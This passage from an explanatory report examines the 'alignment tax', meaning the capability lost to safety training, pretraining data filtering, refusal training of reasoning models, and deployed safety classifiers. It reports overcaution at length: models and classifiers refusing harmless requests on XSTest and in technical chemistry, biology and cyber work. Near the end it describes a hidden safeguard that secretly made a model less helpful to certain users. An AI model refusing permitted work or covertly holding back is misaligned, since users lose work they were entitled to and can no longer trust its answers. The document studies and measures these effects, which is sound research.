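| Strength λ | Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard (%) | Llama3.1-8B: mathematics | Llama3.1-8B: Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 8.3 | 57.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.5 | 60.1 | 14.0 |
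| 1.0 | 72.7 | 45.1 | 60.7 | 24.4 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 29.8 |
| 2.0 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 34.3 |

At normal strength, Qwen's mathematics score fell by 12% and Llama's rose by 6%. At double strength, Qwen's score was down 20% and Llama's was down 4%. Qwen may have lost more because it started 25 points higher. Increasing the strength from 1.5 to 2 lowered Qwen's mathematics score further without increasing the judge's preference.

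Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Qwen lost about one point at normal strength, and Llama gained a fraction of a point. Zhu and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so these figures measure the effect of preference training as a whole rather than the effect of safeguards.

Some of the damage came from gaps in the training data. The preference data contained only single questions, and Qwen became worse at answering follow-ups. At double strength, its score for second answers fell from 7.0 to 5.6 out of 10. In one case, after a puzzle about parked cars, the model was asked for the car colours "from last to first" and listed colours by popularity. The score of a version that had first trained longer on full conversations fell only from 7.2 to 7.1.

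### Removing dangerous knowledge during pretraining

All of these methods teach a model to withhold what it knows. Developers can also try to prevent it from learning dangerous material by filtering the pretraining text. Filtering causes little forgetting, but it imposes a different tax because the filter may also discard useful text, and developers can't correct a mistake without pretraining again.

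In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The models showed no loss on unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the removed knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection if the model can search for the missing documents.

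Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered the model's accuracy on questions about them from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general benchmarks did not drop noticeably.

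A filter has to classify an enormous number of documents and will miss some dangerous ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore tried to collect dangerous knowledge in a reserved set of parameters so that they could remove it later. Training on documents labelled as dangerous changed only these parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. An unlabelled dangerous document can still change the rest of the model, but it tends to affect mainly the reserved parameters because they already handle similar text.

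The researchers tested this on Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When some labels were wrong, their method removed biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method for making a finished model unlearn a subject. The test model was tiny by current standards, and deleting the reserved parameters also removes any general knowledge that ends up in them.

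### Converting a higher loss into extra computation

Benchmark scores are too coarse to detect a small cost of filtering. Researchers can instead use the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A difference of 0.01 in this loss means little to a buyer, but it can be converted into computation, because loss falls predictably as developers train with more of it. Over a wide range, the loss L from an amount of computation C roughly follows

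$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-k}$$

where E is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and A and k come from fitting the curve to several unfiltered models. If a filtered model trained with computation C has a loss of L_safe, the curve gives the smaller amount C′ with which an unfiltered model would have done equally well. The ratio is

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{safe}} - E}{L_{\text{base}} - E}\right)^{1/k}$$

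Suppose E is 1.70, k is 0.15, and filtering raises the loss from 2.20 to 2.21. The removable part of the loss grows from 0.50 to 0.51, a factor of 1.02. Raising 1.02 to the power 1/0.15 gives 1.14, so the filtered model would need about 14% more computation to reach a loss of 2.20, although filtering raised its loss by less than half a percent.

This compute ratio is the closest counterpart in language models to the sample ratio. For a model of fixed size, computation is proportional to the number of training tokens, so the two ratios are the same if the models on the curve differ only in how long they trained. Developers with more computation usually enlarge the model too, and the compute ratio then reflects what they spend on computing more than how much data they need.

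The conversion assumes that more training would close the gap at the usual rate. This is reasonable if the filter only reduced the amount of text, but not if it removed all the documents on some harmless subject. The gap also depends on the test text. A filter for dangerous virology might not measurably change the model's loss on average web pages but greatly increase its loss on ordinary biology, so researchers need to measure loss on neighbouring subjects separately.

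*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered medical content from training data by individual token instead of by whole document. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering did less harm to other abilities than document filtering. The largest filtered models performed on medical text like unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, and the effect grew with model size. A large compute ratio is a success on a subject the developer wants to remove, so the ratio can measure the safety gained as well as the alignment tax.

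### Whether safety itself can produce a bonus

Some alignment researchers conclude from the history of RLHF that the alignment tax can be negative. Aligned models are less toxic than raw ones and much more useful, and the leading developers all adopted RLHF because a raw model couldn't compete. If more safety techniques also made models more useful, commercial pressure would spread them without regulation.

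Critics reply that preference training teaches a model to be both helpful, which customers want, and harmless, which sometimes means refusing them. A bonus from the combined training could come entirely from the helpfulness part. The early studies can't rule this out. InstructGPT had no harmlessness training, as Bai and colleagues point out, and the prompt of Askell and colleagues contained no refusals. Bai and colleagues did train for harmlessness, but they report a bonus relative to a raw model, which had received neither kind of training.

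Their own data show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense because the most harmful answer to a question about robbing a bank is often the one that answers it best. The conflict was smaller in larger preference models, which improved on both goals together. RLHF on both kinds of data produced assistants that were very helpful and much harder to provoke into harmful answers than those trained only to help.

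The experiments with LoRA and NSPO come closer to isolating the effect of harmlessness training, because they add refusals to models that already follow instructions. Consistent with the critics' account, these models mostly lost a little capability, and the few gains were much smaller than the improvement from turning a raw model into an assistant.

The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Suppose an agent checks its plans for both mistakes and possible harm before acting. It will probably outperform an agent that never checks its plans, which looks like an alignment bonus. Compared with an agent that checks only for mistakes, it spends slightly more time and occasionally abandons a profitable plan, which is a small tax. A developer who has already built both checks can drop the check for harm and keep most of the benefit.

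A bonus is more plausible when customers want the safety property for its own sake. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, and a false answer is a product defect as well as a safety problem. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train for truthfulness even if no rival does, but much less reason to train a model to refuse paying customers.

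## Experiments on safety training of reasoning models

Some of the largest losses from teaching a language model to refuse appear in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) halved one model's accuracy by training it on 1,000 examples, a loss about as large as InstructGPT's worst from preference training. Later experiments avoided most of that loss and suggest that the measured drop partly reflected things other than lost reasoning ability.

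### Fixed refusals and reasoned refusals

Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from the non-reasoning model Qwen-32B-instruct. They fine-tuned all its weights for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote a long chain of thought for each question.

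They then asked the model 1,000 new harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. They measured accuracy on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 easier problems) and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
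| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then fixed refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Dividing the accuracy lost by the harmful answers removed gives a price for each point of safety:

$$\text{fixed: } \frac{63.4-32.5}{60.4-0.8} = 0.52 \qquad \text{reasoned: } \frac{63.4-56.3}{60.4-30.8} = 0.24$$

Training on reasoned refusals seems to lose less accuracy for each point of reduction in harmful answers, but it left the model giving harmful answers nearly twice as often as the ordinary model it came from. Switching to fixed refusals cuts harmful answers from 30.8% to 0.8% and lowers accuracy by another 23.8 points, or 0.79 points for each point of reduction. A method's average accuracy loss can be low simply because training stopped before the reductions that lower accuracy most.

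Training on fixed refusals also left the model less accurate than the ordinary model, so on these tests it erased the whole gain from reasoning training. The smaller loss from reasoned refusals is less certain, because nearly half of it comes from AIME24, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. With fixed refusals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 0.34 points of accuracy for each point by which harmful answers fell, and LIMO-32B lost 0.52. With reasoned refusals, the DeepSeek model lost only 1 point of accuracy, but its harmful answers fell by just 8.6 points. LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and became slightly more harmful.

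### Reasoning training had weakened the safeguards first

The table also shows that reasoning training reduced safety. It raised accuracy by 22.6 points, but it also raised the rate of harmful answers by 43.7 points, from 16.7% to 60.4%. The safety training that followed was partly reversing this increase.

Some of the increase may come from thinking itself, since reasoning through a harmful request step by step can lead a model to help. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, isolated this effect with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes they tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, with 8 billion. The models and tests differ, but these increases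 are far smaller than the 43.7 points for s1.1-32B, which suggests that most of that model's increase came from fine-tuning that overwrote its refusals.

Latif and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. On one set of harmful requests, the base model shared by both versions gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the finished reasoning version 7.6%, and the finished ordinary version 3.9%. The two versions were trained on different data, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. But the result shows that a fully trained reasoning model can give far fewer unsafe answers than s1.1-32B did.

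### Refusals in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost only 1 point because a related model had written the SafeChain examples, so they already resembled what this model would write. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a distribution-gap hypothesis in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make the training text more probable. Under the hypothesis, small changes are enough if the model already assigns the text a fairly high probability, but text in an unfamiliar style requires larger changes, which also disturb the model's reasoning about other subjects.

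To test this, they asked the target model to rewrite each safety example in its own words, handling the chain of thought and the answer separately. They kept the original wherever the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or the model commented on the instructions instead of following them. Then they trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model, on either the original or the rewritten examples, using the same settings. Before safety training, the model had an average accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

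| Safety examples | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

For DirectRefusal, rewriting reduced the accuracy lost per point of safety gained from 0.64 points to 0.16. However, unsafe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests, rose from 1.2% to 8.8%, an increase the average safety score does not show.

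Rewriting a dataset can change its variety as well as its style. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought 1,000 times, and R1-ACT puts every example through the same three steps, so both become more varied when a model rephrases them. STAR-1 already contains varied reasoning, and rewriting it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. Repetition may therefore have caused as much of the loss as unfamiliar style did.

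Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of the hypothesis in *ThinkSafe*. They had two small reasoning models write safety examples under the same instruction to refuse harmful prompts, then trained each model on the other's text. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on text from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, but only 0.5 when trained on its own. DeepSeek is a weaker reasoner, and Qwen may have copied some of its habits, but imitation alone doesn't explain why Qwen ended up about 11 points below DeepSeek.

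Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the trained model's answers to mathematics problems became less similar to the original model's. This is weaker evidence, because a model that stops solving problems will also stop writing text similar to the original's. The result is also noisy, since training on 600 original examples gave 16.4% accuracy in one experiment and 29.0% in another.

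Accuracy also depended on the number of examples, falling from 56.6% with 100 original examples to 16.4% with 600. Ten fixed refusals raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, so much of the accuracy loss may come from training long after the model has learned to refuse. Over-refusal appeared sooner than the accuracy loss. Before training, the model declined none of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to look harmful. It declined 48% after ten examples and 50% after 1,000.

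### Answers cut off at 5,000 tokens

Xie and colleagues limited the chain of thought and the answer to 5,000 tokens combined. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size without reasoning training, scored 57.4%. s1.1-7B probably scored lower because it often reached the limit before finishing its chain of thought, since reasoning training is unlikely to have erased half of the model's knowledge.

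When a limit stops the model from finishing some questions, its score is the share of questions it finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. Suppose a model finishes 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right. After safety training it thinks less, finishes 80 and gets 48 right. Its score rises by 8 points, although its accuracy on finished questions falls from 80% to 60%. If safety training made it think for longer, the limit would exaggerate the loss in accuracy instead.

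Refusals are a likelier explanation than truncation for the collapse after training on fixed refusals. Those examples teach the model to think briefly, so truncation probably isn't the cause. Xie and colleagues report that the trained models kept repeating phrases from the safety examples, and they blame this for the low similarity of the models' answers to mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing gives about 10%, the model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3%. Like Llama's below-chance score after full fine-tuning on refusals, this suggests that the model often chose no option.

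Some scores look wrong for other reasons. The ordinary Qwen model got only 19.2% on MATH500, while Mou and colleagues measured 71.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same test in their LoRA experiments. Ordinary models write fairly short solutions, so the scoring software may have failed to recognise correct answers. Huang's group and Xie's both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five epochs at the same learning rate. GPQA accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two studies (23 and 25 points), but MATH500 accuracy fell by 43 points in Huang's and only 18 in Xie's.

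Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025, *Beyond SFT*) allowed 32,000 tokens, enough for most chains of thought to finish. They found no average loss from supervised training on STAR-1, the dataset that had lowered the score of Xie's model by 17 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 54.5% on four reasoning tests both before and after training, and Qwen3-8B went from 67.7% to 68.1%. The higher token limit may not fully explain the difference from Xie's result, because Jia and colleagues also used different models and a learning rate one-tenth as large.

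Some losses remained even with a generous limit. Training on another set of examples, R2D-R1, lowered the two models' averages by 4 and 8 points. Training on SafeChain lowered Qwen3-8B's average by 3 points and made the model less safe, cutting its refusals of risky requests on the AIR-Bench test from 40% to 29%. The losses in average score are still much smaller than the 31 points lost in Huang's experiment.

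Lee and colleagues found that training on fixed refusals can also cause little loss of accuracy on reasoning tests. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters, and average accuracy changed by between −4.7 and +1.9 points. But the trained models refused between 8% and 84% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

Training on self-written examples avoided most of this over-refusal. It cut Qwen3-8B's harmful responses on HarmBench from 35.1% to 9.1%, while over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Average reasoning accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but it is doubtful that safety training improved reasoning. All the gain came from GPQA, and the average on the other three tests hardly changed. Every other safety method tested also raised the GPQA score by at least 7 points, so the original model's score was probably too low for some reason unrelated to safety.

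### Reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning together

Huang and Xie used only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, so the training text stays close to its usual style. Jia and colleagues applied both methods to the same STAR-1 prompts. The DeepSeek model refused 66% of AIR-Bench requests after reinforcement learning, 59% after supervised fine-tuning, and 26% before either. Reinforcement learning also raised its average reasoning score by 1.4 points.

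In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2026, first released in October 2025), Peng, Chen and colleagues made the safety problems harder by starting the model's chain of thought with another model's bad reasoning on half of the safety prompts. This reasoning favored helping with harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The model earned a high reward only if it noticed the mistake and still reached a good answer.

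The next table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama. The middle column shows ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts, without the flawed beginnings.

| Test (higher is better) | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
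| Helpfulness on harmless requests, XSTest | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| AIME24 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

The flawed beginnings made the model safer and prevented the drop in helpfulness that ordinary reinforcement learning caused. Mathematics scores also rose, but this was not an alignment bonus, since 3,000 of the 5,000 prompts were mathematics problems from the same sources as MATH500 and GSM8K. On AIME24, which came from a different source, the model did no better than before.

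*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains on both kinds of problem at once. The paper calls its rewards verifiable. Software can check a mathematics answer or run a program, but another language model, GPT-4o, grades safety. It scores whether the chain of thought assesses the danger, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether a refusal offers useful alternatives.

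At each training step, SAVeR² works out one change to the weights that would improve safety, g_s, and one that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that opposes reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose g_r, the direction that improves reasoning, is (1, 0). A safety change of (−3, 4) would undo some reasoning, so SAVeR² changes it to (0, 4). A change of (3, 4) helps reasoning, so SAVeR² leaves it alone. NSPO, which protects general abilities by blocking directions, would reduce both changes to (0, 4) and lose the second one's benefit to reasoning. SAVeR²'s protection holds only for small steps and for abilities that the reasoning problems exercise.

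| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of about 0.01 points of general ability per point of safety, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The average also doesn't count over-refusal, and this version refused 48% of harmless requests, up from 5% before training. Adding harmless but dangerous-looking requests to the training data lowered this to 22%, while the average score on two safety tests fell from 99% to 96%.

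Reinforcement learning alone did not keep the loss small. When Sun and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a single reward for safe responses, it lost 3.8 points of general ability, about the same as the 4.0 points it lost from supervised training on STAR-1. Leaving the reasoning problems out of SAVeR² lowered the model's score on MATH500 from 93.1% to 90.6% and on LiveCodeBench from 33.7% to 30.1%. Including reasoning problems in safety training therefore helped preserve the model's abilities, much as mixing in pretraining text had done for InstructGPT.

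This practice also makes the alignment tax harder to measure, because the model had extra training in mathematics and programming as well as in safety. A fairer baseline is the same model after the mathematics and programming training alone. If that training helps at all, the true tax is larger than the one in the table.

Reinforcement learning can also trade a loss of performance for more computing time. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning took 21.3 hours and raised reasoning accuracy from 45.0% to 45.7%. Supervised training on self-written examples took about 3 hours, including the time to write them, and gave 44.0% accuracy with better safety scores. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts raised accuracy to 45.5% and took less than half an hour longer.

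### What sequential training says about frontier developers

Huang and colleagues describe their two stages, reasoning first and safety second, as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models. Their version omits an important step that they note in DeepSeek's report on R1, a final stage of reinforcement learning that improves helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning at the same time. A model that keeps training on mathematics while it learns to refuse harmful requests is less likely to forget the mathematics. A developer that saw accuracy fall by half would also change the training method before releasing the model.

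The 31-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how much capability a frontier developer would lose through safety training. It is more relevant to a company that downloads an open reasoning model and trains it to refuse harmful requests, because such a company often lacks the original training data and the computing power to repeat the earlier stages. Even that company would avoid most of the loss by using LoRA or self-written examples.

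Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which provides the closest evidence at frontier scale. The share of safe final answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses whose chain of thought also handled the risk properly rose from 38% to 73%. The MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, from 86.6% to 85.3%, but it may not reflect losses in other skills, since the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose while its programming got worse.

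Joint training also can't remove all of the alignment tax. Practice protects skills that don't conflict with refusing, such as algebra, but it doesn't teach a model how to handle a harmless question about poisons. Over-refusal remained high in SAVeR² even after training to reduce it. For a frontier developer, over-refusal may be a larger part of the alignment tax than lost reasoning ability.

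## Measurements on deployed systems and what the losses are worth in a market

Developers of the largest models publish a few figures on how much safeguards reduce the usefulness of their deployed products. The reduction is now small for ordinary questions about sensitive subjects, but much larger in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, where safeguards do not reliably distinguish research from misuse.

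### Refusal rates on current models

Over-refusal was obvious in 2023. Meta's open model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and partly refused another 21.6%, according to My Weird Prompts' *When Your AI Says No to Everything*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a typical example of such a prompt, "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program.

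Recent models do far better on Anthropic's own test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model's safety report, describes a set of prompts that are sensitive but appropriate to answer, in seven languages and across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. A matching set of harmful prompts measures how often the model avoids helping. Anthropic ran both sets without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation) and again with the one used on claude.ai.

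| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt (%) | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai (%) | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt (%) | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 96.94 | 98.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 97.46 | 98.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 97.71 | 98.29 |

The system prompt made Fable 5 safer but raised over-refusal from almost nothing to about one in 200 harmless sensitive requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common these requests and harmful ones are. If a million requests include 10,000 that are sensitive but harmless and 1,000 that are harmful, the system prompt causes 48 more refusals of harmless requests and prevents about 16 harmful answers.

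Other benchmarks can give very different rates for the same model, because their designers look for different things. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) introduces OverBench, a pool of 450,000 generated prompts that are harmless but that particular models tend to refuse. A high rate on OverBench therefore doesn't mean that a model often refuses its users. Rates also depend on how answers are scored. aiXamine, a testing platform, uses a language model to judge whether each answer engaged with the request or refused it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open models, used two judges from different model families, analysed where they disagreed, and concluded that over-refusal depends heavily on the benchmark, the judge and the setting in which people use the model.

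A model can also achieve a low refusal rate on harmless prompts by refusing nothing. RefusalBench therefore combines 235 harmless prompts with 75 that a model should refuse, and scores each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the others. A perfect model would score 1. DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 almost never refused either kind of prompt, so each scored 0.01.

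### The computing overhead of classifiers

Many products also run classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's 2025 version raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation spent on answering by 23.7%. Anthropic estimates that the successor to that version adds about 1% to computation for Claude Opus 4.0. The successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, collects these figures.

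Most of the saving comes from running the most computationally demanding check on only some exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system. The first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while answering, so it adds almost no computation. An external classifier then examines only the exchanges that look suspicious. For example, if the external classifier used a fifth as much computation as the answer, running it on every exchange would add 20%, while running it on one exchange in 20 would add 1%. Anthropic's researchers found that combining a probe with a small external classifier used a hundredth of the computation that the classifier needed alone.

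The 1% may not carry over to other products, because a classifier of a given size is a larger percentage of the cost when it guards a small, cheap model. OpenAI also monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the compute cost as significant but doesn't give a number.

A classifier can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse some users often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. Few people ask such questions, so these errors barely affect the average, but a chemist might find the product unusable. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection. A developer can therefore reduce refusals by paying for more computation, and a low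 computing overhead is less impressive if it comes with a high error rate in technical fields.

### One model with and without its safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered a single model under two names, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Fable is open to everyone and has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and other risky subjects. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky request in Anthropic's apps, they pass it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8.

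Version 5.1 of both Mythos and Fable appeared in September. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reproduces Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a final-performance loss of 8%. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. The benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics processors but, as paddo points out, contains no cybersecurity tasks, so the loss came from false alarms.

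The size of the loss is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the 5.1-point gap is less than two standard errors from zero. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence than the statistics, since the company could see which tasks its safeguards had interrupted. According to the footnote, the test used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so customers may lose less.

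Outside testers found a similar pattern with Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, saw Opus 4.8 take over on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the answers from Opus and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both sets are useful because app users get the answer from Opus, while a company that connects its own software to Fable gets an error unless it has set up a fallback.

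Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions that triggered these safeguards at under 5%. In the other sessions, Anthropic considered Fable's performance effectively the same as that of Mythos, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The over-refusal table leaves out these switches to Opus, because a harmless question that Opus answers doesn't count as refused.

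False alarms have also become rarer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Paddo reports that version 5.1 cut false alarms from the cyber safeguards by 60%. Anthropic still expected to block some harmless work, because it had chosen a wider safety margin for the new model's stronger cyber skills.

Mythos may be the wrong baseline for a customer who can't get it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to Fable was Opus, and that without Fable, Opus would have answered every request instead of one in 20. On that view, the safeguards gave most customers a better model, since Anthropic would not have released Fable to the public without them. The argument is right about what Anthropic's customers could buy in June, but it doesn't apply to a customer whose alternative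 is a rival's equally capable model with looser safeguards.

### What developers do not publish

Fable and Mythos share the same weights, including whatever the model learned about refusing, so comparing them measures the effect of the classifiers but not of safety training. To measure the effect of safety training, a developer would have to run ordinary capability tests on both the released model and a helpful-only version. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 and used it to test for dangerous biological knowledge. According to a footnote in the system card, the company did not directly compare this version's performance with the final model's, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version also came from an earlier point in training, so a comparison would have mixed the effect of safety training with that of later training.

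Outsiders can't easily fill the gap by removing refusals from open models. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that existing helpful-only models still refused some requests, followed instructions poorly in some settings and sometimes became misaligned in unrelated ways.

OpenAI shows over-refusal in a chart that plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra improves on earlier OpenAI models in both respects, but the text gives no rate to compare with Anthropic's. Neither company's card gives separate figures for the financial cost of safety training, the weeks safety work added before release, or the number of customers who left because of refusals.

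Customers may also care about a safeguard far more than its frequency suggests. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that made it less helpful to people building frontier language models. It affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*), but users who knew the model might secretly hold back had reason to doubt all its answers on the subject. After users objected, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to Opus.

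### Lost points as months of progress

Benchmark points lost to safeguards are easier to judge as a delay, meaning the time a developer needs to regain them. The delay is the number of points lost divided by the yearly rate of progress on the same benchmark.

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench table contains both numbers. Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 42.0%, and Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 55.8%. That is a gain of 13.8 points in 84 days, or about 60 points per year:

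$$\text{equivalent delay} = \frac{5.1}{60} = 0.085 \text{ years} \approx 1 \text{ month}$$

The safeguards therefore left Fable 5.1 about a month behind where it would otherwise have been on this test. The rate of progress comes from only two models by one company, and it can't last on a scale that ends at 100. The rate may also be too high, because Fable 5 lost points to its own safeguards. If half of the 13.8-point gain came from fewer interruptions, the underlying model improved at 30 points per year, and the delay was about two months.

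A month of equivalent delay affects fewer tasks than releasing a month late. Fable 5.1 was a month behind only on tasks that set off its safeguards and matched Mythos on everything else, whereas a late release deprives every customer of every improvement.

Developers can release a model sooner by accepting more false alarms, or delay it to reduce them. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", accepting that they would catch harmless requests. More precise biology safeguards arrived 59 days after launch. Waiting for them would have spared biologists most of the false alarms but delayed the release for everyone by two months.

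### Overhead as a change in price

If a developer passes the whole cost of its classifiers on to customers, the percentage rise in price is the overhead multiplied by the share of the price that pays for inference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the November price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A long coding session with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $12. Anthropic doesn't publish its inference costs, so suppose they are half the price, or $6.

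| Classifier overhead | Added cost per session | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.06 | 0.5% |
| 23.7% | $1.42 | 11.9% |

Six cents is trivial next to Anthropic's other price changes, since version 5.2 costs 20% less per token than version 5.1. The same session would have cost $15 at the old prices, which is $3 more. An extra $1.42 would have used up almost half of that saving.

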